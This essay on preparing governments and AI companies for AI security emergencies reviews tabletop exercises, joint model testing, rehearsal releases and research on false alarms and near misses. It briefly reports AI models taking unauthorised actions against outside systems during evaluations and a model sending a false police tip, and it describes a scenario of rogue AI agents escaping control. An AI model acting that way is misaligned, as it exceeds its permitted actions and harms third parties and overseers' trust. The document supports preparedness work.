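On 13 June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, and worked out how they would share information and cooperate after an attack involving an AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA kept the details of the simulated incident secret, as organisers usually do. Participants said they had learned whom to contact and how to spot new threats.

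CISA planned to publish a playbook by the end of 2024 and then test it in a second exercise, according to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024). Instead, it held the second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, before publication and used both exercises to refine the playbook, which came out in January 2025.

CISA produced a plan within seven months, which is a better record than Britain's after Exercise Alice. But its second exercise tested the draft, so nobody had tested the finished version. The agency promised regular updates but does not appear to have published a later test or an account of how companies have used the playbook.

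The playbook probably could not have prevented the confusion of June 2026. It deals mainly with sharing information, and in June the warnings reached officials quickly. Officials had difficulty judging the warnings and choosing a remedy. Attendance may also have mattered. Washington Technology's list of companies at the first exercise includes Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, whose executives officials later said they struggled to reach.

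### Games about AI races and AI crises

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies that compete to develop advanced AI over several simulated years. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reported facilitators' observations from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Races between teams were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to sustain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

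The games' rules reflect the designers' beliefs about how AI will develop, so a race that ends badly may show little more than what the designers expected. The games are better evidence of how people behave under those rules, for example when they have signed an agreement and suspect a rival of breaking it. It is unknown how the games affected the players' work, because the only evidence of any effect on them is the facilitators' impressions. The results of a planned survey do not appear to have been published.

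RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises about a single crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation from the players.

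The scenario opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computers.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to prepare for conflict with China while seeking its help, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do this selectively or knew which companies to call.

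Smith and colleagues present identifying attackers quickly as a leading need. The scenario made that finding likely, because players had to respond without being told who the attacker was. Problems that only some players noticed are more informative. One group realised that the AI agents had probably compromised the phone and internet systems that everyone's plans relied on. Players in two groups discussed how to advise the public, and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

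These sessions were also more useful as research than as practice for government. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the last session. The other three sessions had six officials among 39 players, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The report's next steps are further exercises, and it names no agency that had agreed to build what the players asked for.

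RAND has used the same format for other dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year while an American company claims to have built it already. Players wanted a credible way to check such a claim. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better early warning of biological threats among the capabilities players wanted.

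Repeating these exercises takes few resources. Girven, a RAND researcher, reported in October 2025 that the team had run 52 sessions on nine scenarios in about a year, using just over 1,400 hours of players' time, less than one full-time employee works in a year. That figure excludes the time RAND's staff spent on preparation. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

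#### Senior officials in Europe and Canada

RAND's European branch, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, involved more senior people in their exercises. They ran one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government loses the influence it had over the first developer.

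The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They could not assess the model independently, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. They found international negotiations too slow. Afterwards they wanted agreed thresholds, their own technical experts and regular channels for information from developers.

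The report came out on 1 July 2026, just after the US government and Anthropic ended a real dispute over how serious a jailbreak was. A simulation can evidently expose this kind of gap in an afternoon, without taking a product away from its users.

A simulation can also prepare people for political pressures that differ from those in a real emergency. In the FlowGPT scenario, acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product, so players had a reason to hesitate. In June 2026 the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic and acted within a day. An official who had learned from the game to avoid delay would not have been prepared for the risk of acting too quickly. The players also practised a minister's job rather than their own, although senior officials who advise ministers may still learn from this. No account of what the three governments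 changed appears to have been published.

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI scenarios in spring 2025 with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommended that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, but described its findings as preliminary and as a basis for more detailed planning. No follow-up appears to have been published.

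### Joint tests by government AI institutes

The network of government AI institutes holds joint testing exercises, in which staff from several countries test the same models and compare methods. The staff practise measurement but not deciding how to respond to an emergency.

The United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan led the first test in November 2024, according to a summary by South Korea's institute, Korea AISI. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and general knowledge in several languages, and found that the institutes needed consistent methods. The next test, in February 2025, covered two other models in ten languages and included questions on safety and hacking. It showed that translations were imperfect, graders had to make subjective judgements and automatic grading had limits.

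The institutes then turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the subjects, and says the work built on the two earlier tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part. The institutes repeated the work and took up earlier problems each time, which most of the tabletop exercises have not been shown to do.

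Shared measurement methods would have helped in June 2026 by letting institutes compare the jailbroken Fable 5 with weaker models. But the institutes have practised at the pace of a research project, while officials in June had only hours. The United States, which had helped lead the first test, was also not listed as a participant in the test of agents. The institutes could test their speed by sending one another an unfamiliar jailbreak and asking for a comparison by the next morning.

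### Exercises planned after Mythos Preview

Since Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April 2026, financial authorities have announced the most definite plans. In a letter to the G20 at the end of August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, called cyber risk from advanced AI the financial system's "most immediate concern". Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey asked firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once.

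In October, G7 finance ministers and central bankers agreed to hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). Sellers's *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (2026) describes them as tabletop drills. The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of whether financial firms can withstand disruption. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) adds that the Bank is preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous incidents.

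These plans suit the people who would have to keep banks running. Participants can also fail a stress test, if the regulator decides beforehand how quickly they must restore a service. But the announcements concern the victims of an attack and their regulators, and do not mention a role for the AI developer, who might have to withdraw a model or explain how someone had misused it.

AI companies are also preparing for emergencies. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately planning for the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. They are concentrating on educating members of Congress, because they want to shape the laws that would follow. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios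 in preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. No findings from these exercises appear to have been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies also practise limiting the damage.

### What simulations and releases can each practise

A public release gives government practice in emergency response only if something goes wrong, whereas the organisers of a simulation can decide when something goes wrong and who has to deal with it. But a release is much better at supplying what organisers cannot easily invent, such as the odd requests of millions of customers. Releasing a model only to vetted testers falls between the two.

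| What people need to practise | Tabletop exercise | Access for vetted testers | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling harmful requests from harmless ones | Hardly at all | Partly, because testers are not typical users | Well |
| Resisting attackers | No | Well against skilled testers who are paid for success | Well, if the model is worth attacking |
| Judging a reported jailbreak | Well, if the evidence is realistic | Well, if testers find one | Only if somebody reports one |
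| Withdrawing a profitable model | The procedure, but little of the pressure | The procedure | Fully, but only in a real emergency |
| Responding to a company's warning | Well, if the right officials attend | Partly, if government testers take part | Only if there is something to warn about |
| Handling a catastrophe | Yes, within the organisers' imagination | No | No, if the model is as harmless as expected |

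Commercial pressure is the hardest thing to simulate. An executive who halts sales in a simulation loses nothing and faces no angry customers. A company could add some pressure by giving the executive 90 minutes to decide while its head of sales argues for keeping the model available, using a real estimate of the lost revenue. Experiments with athletes and police officers suggest that even artificial pressure can help, though they tested individuals, not companies.

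Simulations are also weak on technical detail. A player can announce that engineers will repair the classifier by the evening, and unless a facilitator objects, the repair works. In a real release, the repair may also block harmless requests, as happened with Fable 5. Engineers therefore learn more from real traffic. Officials and executives mostly have to decide with incomplete information, so they lose less by practising in a simulation. A company that wants both kinds of practice could hold a tabletop exercise before each release, then use the release to check the exercise's technical assumptions.

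### Practice that falls between the two

#### Vetted testers

Anthropic's bug bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 and its limited release of Mythos Preview in 2026 both gave selected outsiders access to something the public did not have. This kind of access lets a company practise vetting and monitoring real people, and choose testers skilled enough to break its safeguards. The company can also use its most dangerous model, so the lessons depend less on carrying over from a weak system to a strong one.

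Testing a model privately can still cause harm. Martin reports that models took unauthorised actions against outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. Those tests had no public users but affected organisations that had not agreed to take part. A company that chooses private testing over release still needs to isolate the model and decide in advance whom to tell if isolation fails.

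#### Unannounced tests of reporting channels

A reporting channel is easy to test without telling the people who staff it. An outside researcher could send a company a convincing jailbreak report late on a Saturday and measure how long it takes for a person to reply, for someone to reproduce the problem, and for the right official to hear of it. Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to xAI in 2025 was an accidental test. Anthropic has since promised to monitor its main channels around the clock, and a deliberate test would show whether it does.

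Testing institutions with a false report about an AI model needs more care than the communications exercises that English hospitals hold, because an official who believes the report might order a company to shut the model down. One senior person at each organisation should therefore know about the test and be able to stop it. The organisers could also use a real but harmless jailbreak, so that engineers have something to reproduce. If the tests are too frequent, staff may assume that every weekend report is another test.

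#### Replaying June 2026

Officials and companies could also replay the events of 12 June with the people who would handle the next case. Participants would receive only what was known at each hour, beginning with Amazon's report, and would have to decide whether to leave the model alone, ask for a repair, restrict access or shut it down. They should include the Commerce Department, its AI testers, the NSA, Anthropic and a company in Amazon's position. The organisers could use real documents, so they would not have to invent a plausible dispute.

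Everyone knows how the events of June ended, so a faithful replay would mostly test memory, and the people involved might defend what they did. The organisers could change the key fact, which is what the jailbreak unlocks. In some sessions it would allow nothing that weaker models couldn't already do, and in others it would unlock the full abilities of Mythos. Players who ordered a shutdown in every session, or in none, would not be using the evidence.

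Such replays could also test a remedy, such as Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Organisers could give the scale to half of the groups, chosen at random. If it raised the share of groups choosing a proportionate response from 30% to 70%, a trial with 26 groups in each half would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND ran that many sessions, 52 in total, in about a year, whereas a comparable trial using real emergencies could take decades. The simulated trial would measure decisions in a game, and detecting a smaller improvement would require many more groups.

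Finding enough officials would be difficult, but people in similar jobs could take part in most of the sessions, with the officials who would make the real decisions joining only a few. The organisers would also need the evidence that officials saw in June, including the unpublished Amazon report.

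## What people learn from warnings and releases that end harmlessly

A rehearsal release, unlike a simulation, will usually end without an incident, because the company picks a model it expects to be fairly harmless. People may then conclude that warnings about dangerous AI are exaggerated, or that the precautions worked. An uneventful release is weak evidence for either conclusion, because a model with limited capabilities would probably have done little damage anyway.

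The harmless release of a weak model gives little evidence that later models will be safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that next year's models will be dangerous. This year's weak model has a 2% chance of doing visible harm if next year's models will be dangerous, and a 1% chance if they won't. After a harmless release, that person should lower the 50% to 49.7%. If this year's model were stronger, and the 2% were 20%, a harmless release should lower the estimate to 44.7%. Such a release also gives little evidence that safeguards work, because faulty ones rarely lead to harm on a model that few people want to attack.

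People do not always reason this way. Much of the evidence on how they reason comes from storms, and it covers both false alarms, in which the danger never arrives, and near misses, in which the danger is real but luck prevents the harm.

### False alarms

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the area and period the warning covers. Forecasters have long worried that people will stop taking shelter in response.

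In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that prove false). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. The national ratio fell over the period, which they estimate reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. They also concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by detecting more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms, because the harm from the false alarms would roughly offset the benefit of the added detections.

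This study counted casualties and did not observe what people did when they heard a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked how they had responded. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such relationship in four online surveys in the south-eastern states.

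The table converts their results to a common scale, with margins of error calculated from the published statistics.

| Study | Respondents | Odds of taking action where the county's false-alarm ratio was ten points higher | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 | 18% lower | 29% lower to 6% lower |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | About 2,000 | 6% higher | 3% lower to 15% higher |
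| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | About 2,000 | 3% higher | 6% lower to 13% higher |

The gap is probably too wide to be due to chance. More likely, the studies differ because they compared different places in different ways. The telephone survey covered 804 people but only about 17 different false-alarm ratios, because everyone in a county has the same ratio. Anything else that varied between those places could have produced the pattern. Lim and colleagues had many more counties and allowed for differences between states. But they asked about a past tornado that some respondents may have remembered poorly, and most of their counties had very high ratios. For about 30% of their respondents, every recent tornado warning in the county had been false.

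Both surveys found that people hardly notice false alarms, which fits poorly with the theory that people grow tired of them. In the telephone survey, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10. The south-eastern respondents put their local false alarm ratio at 39% on average, when it was about 87%. Trainor and colleagues accept that they cannot fully explain their result, and urge caution about it. People may copy neighbours who stay put, without knowing the neighbours' reasons.

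People may even respond well to a false alarm. When Lim and colleagues asked respondents what they would do after one, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of them. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude than anger. However, people who say in a survey that they would take shelter may not do so when a warning comes.

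An experiment can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning some people more false alarms than others. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had 354 students play a contractor who decides each day whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Students who got 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations to salt followed the advice less, trusted it less and earned less than those who got 29 in 45, though the effect was moderate. Reducing false alarms slightly below the normal level made no significant difference, and very low and very high rates both led to worse decisions. Details of the design are from the journal society's announcement, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015).

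The game also shows why a false alarm need not be a mistake. Salting saves money on average whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20%, because a 20% chance of losing $5,000 is an expected loss of $1,000, the price of salting. If the chance is 30%, the contractor should salt, even though the road would not freeze seven times in ten. Likewise, an AI company that withholds models whenever the possible harm is large enough should expect that withholding them will usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

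Together, these studies suggest that frequent false alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive to warnings, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. They provide little evidence about the effect of a single false alarm. The average respondent to the south-eastern surveys lived in a county with about 13 tornado warnings in five years, while AI companies have rarely withheld a model as too dangerous. The 12% to 29% rise in deaths is larger than the 6% average saving from practice in the invented cost-benefit example earlier, but it comes from places with repeated false alarms. On the other hand, an AI company's warnings may lose credibility faster than the weather service's, because a company that warns about its own model is also advertising it, while the weather service has nothing to sell.

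### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In one version the manager's decisions led to success, in another they led to failure, and in a third the project escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager who failed. In further studies, people told of a near miss chose riskier options than people who were not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

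This suggests that people can know the odds and still act as if the danger were smaller. At an AI company, a safety team might correctly report that a release that caused no harm proves little, and the executives who read the report might still feel comfortable enough to launch the next model sooner.

Even experts may take fewer precautions after escaping harm by chance. In a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, described by Newswise, members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters decided how much flood insurance to buy and whether to leave before a hurricane. In both groups, those who had escaped harm by chance were less willing to evacuate and bought less insurance, and some bought none.

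What people learn from a near miss depends on whether they noticed any harm. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants facing a hurricane were less likely to protect themselves if they knew of an earlier near miss that did no damage than if they knew nothing about past storms. A near miss with visible harm did not have this effect. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

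In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Schneier (2015) reproduces a summary of work from 2012, which found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, contrasts this with seeing it as a disaster that "almost happened". If a house survives a mudslide because of where some trees happened to stand, the owner can conclude that the house is safe or that it needs a retaining wall. People who reach the second conclusion are more likely to take precautions.

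This research suggests that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them. The risk-communication writer Sandman calls the finding "unequivocal", which is too strong because most of the experiments asked about imaginary decisions, and real behaviour can differ. Dillon also describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina after people had evacuated, and the needless evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to evacuate when Fran approached later that year.

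Sandman's own example is still a close parallel to a rehearsal release. Hospital staff who are careless about infection control usually get away with it, and learn that they can break the rules safely. Then a far more dangerous disease arrives, such as Ebola, and the same carelessness can kill them. Staff who had only handled weak AI models could become just as confident in a classifier, even though nobody had been careless.

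What people learn from a harmless incident depends on how they interpret it. In 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip probably did little harm, because the website marked it as spam. But the spam filter was not Anthropic's, and a more convincing tip might have taken up days of detectives' time. Anthropic treated the incident as a near miss and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

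The jailbreak of Fable 5 in June is harder to classify. If it unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, it was a lucky escape, since no attacks were reported. But the public evidence suggests it unlocked only what weaker models could already do, which would make it a false alarm. Officials who believe it was a lucky escape will want to act just as fast next time, while security experts who believe it was a false alarm may pay less attention to the next warning.

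### GPT-2 as an argument against later warnings

GPT-2 is an obvious precedent for anyone who wants to dismiss a warning about a new model. OpenAI held it back in 2019 because of the harm it might do, then published it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, people again questioned a developer's motives for holding back a model. Willison noted that such a warning brings publicity, as OpenAI's critics had seven years earlier, but he still thought Anthropic's caution was probably justified.

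The comparison with GPT-2 is a fair reason to doubt Anthropic's motives, since both Anthropic and OpenAI gained publicity from their warnings. But it gives little reason to doubt what Mythos Preview can do, because OpenAI in 2019 was mostly predicting what people might do with convincing text, whereas Anthropic had measured how well its model could write exploits.

The comparison also counts the 2019 warning as simply wrong, although by Clark's account the misuses did come, mostly years later and with better models. The weather service would still call this a false alarm, because a tornado that arrives after a warning expires does not make the warning correct. But anyone who concluded from the false alarm that the misuses would never come would have learned the wrong lesson.

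The clearest case of GPT-2 being used to argue against caution came from OpenAI itself, in the 2025 account of its history that Brundage disputed. Participants had approved of the lucky project manager's risky decision because it ended well, and OpenAI made the reverse mistake when it used a good outcome to make a careful decision look excessive.

None of this shows that later warnings lost credibility. There appears to be no poll on whether people who remembered GPT-2 were less inclined to believe Anthropic about Mythos. Governments' responses suggest that officials still took such warnings seriously. American officials forced Fable 5 offline about a day after Amazon reported a jailbreak, and financial authorities in several countries began to plan exercises for AI-driven cyberattacks.

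Officials may have believed the warnings about Mythos because it had visibly found flaws in real software. If so, the reputation of earlier warnings hardly mattered, and many officials had probably never heard of GPT-2 anyway. Their response therefore doesn't show how they would treat a warning about a danger that nobody can demonstrate safely, such as help with a biological weapon. The company would be asking them to trust its judgement, so its record would matter much more.

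The June shutdown could set a more damaging precedent than the decision to withhold GPT-2, which inconvenienced some researchers. The government's order took a product away from all its users, and many security experts publicly opposed it.

A survey experiment could cheaply measure how much these episodes reduce belief in later warnings. Researchers would remind a randomly chosen half of the participants about GPT-2 or the June shutdown, then show everyone the same warning about a new model. With about 1,600 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 45% in the share who believed the warning. A similar experiment with officials would be more useful, but it would need far more of them than researchers could easily recruit.

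### Keeping warnings credible

#### Giving probabilities

The remedy with the best evidence is to include a probability in the warning. In the road-salting game, adding the probability of a freeze improved both compliance and the quality of decisions, and did more than reducing false alarms. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study of a similar game, also found that people were more likely to act when given probabilities than when given flat recommendations. A flat recommendation implies certainty, so it loses more credibility when nothing happens. A forecast that combined a probability with a recommendation had most of the benefit of each.

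Weather forecasters can give such numbers because they have records of thousands of similar nights. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophic misuse of AI, and an invented percentage could be worse than none. But a company could start by forecasting events it can soon check. Before a rehearsal release, it might give a 30% chance that outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within eight weeks. If nobody finds one, that wouldn't make the forecast wrong, but after 20 such forecasts outsiders could see whether the company tends to exaggerate.

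#### Announcing that a precaution is practice

If a company says beforehand that it is practising, critics can't easily accuse it afterwards of inventing the excuse. None of the weather studies tested such advance statements, and the GPT-2 case suggests that they are not enough. OpenAI called its decision an experiment from the first day, but many critics judged it by the misuses OpenAI had warned about.

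Opus 4.7 avoided the problem more simply. Anthropic had presented the model as a trial of safeguards, not as a grave danger, so a harmless release could not discredit the company. But presenting a release this way does not prevent the other wrong lesson. If people know that a release is a test of safeguards and nothing bad happens, they are even more likely to think the safeguards passed.

Announcing practice often might also make people less likely to respond to real warnings. In the telephone survey by Trainor and colleagues, about 7% of people thought a "false alarm" meant a test or malfunction of the sirens, and they were slightly more likely to have done nothing when a real warning came. The relationship was very weak and disappeared once the researchers allowed for other factors, so it is at most a reason to watch for the problem.

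#### Stating what would count as failure

If people judge a decision by how it turned out, a company can counter this by writing down in advance a standard that does not depend on whether anyone was hurt. For the Opus 4.7 trial, Anthropic could have said that the safeguards would fail if an outsider found a jailbreak that also worked on Mythos Preview in a private test. Such a jailbreak would then rightly count as a failure even if the person who found it did nothing with it.

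The evidence for setting a standard beforehand is indirect. Dillon and Tinsley argue that organisations lose a chance to learn when they do not hold managers accountable for near misses, but their experiments did not test whether such a standard changes anyone's judgement. It would at least make it harder for a company to redefine success after a near miss.

#### Explaining a false alarm afterwards

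After a tornado warning expires, the weather service has no routine way of telling the public that it was a false alarm, or why, so people supply their own explanations. In the telephone survey, 41% described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, but 35% called it a warning given without good cause, and a few thought forecasters had lied. The Society Pages reports that social scientists believe a simple explanation would help, for example that a tornado had formed but never touched the ground.

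That opinion is plausible but does not come from a test, and the nearest experimental evidence is discouraging. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* tested whether explaining how risk figures led to a recommendation could replace giving the figures themselves, and found little sign that it could. However, the explanation came with the forecast, so one given after a false alarm might work better.

Dillon suggests adding information about the harm that a near miss could have caused. AI companies should follow this advice only when harm really could have occurred. A company that described the quiet release of a weak model as a narrow escape would be exaggerating and would deserve to lose credibility. It would do better to publish how many serious attacks the safeguards faced and how many got through. If the safeguards had faced only three, readers could see that they had barely been tested.
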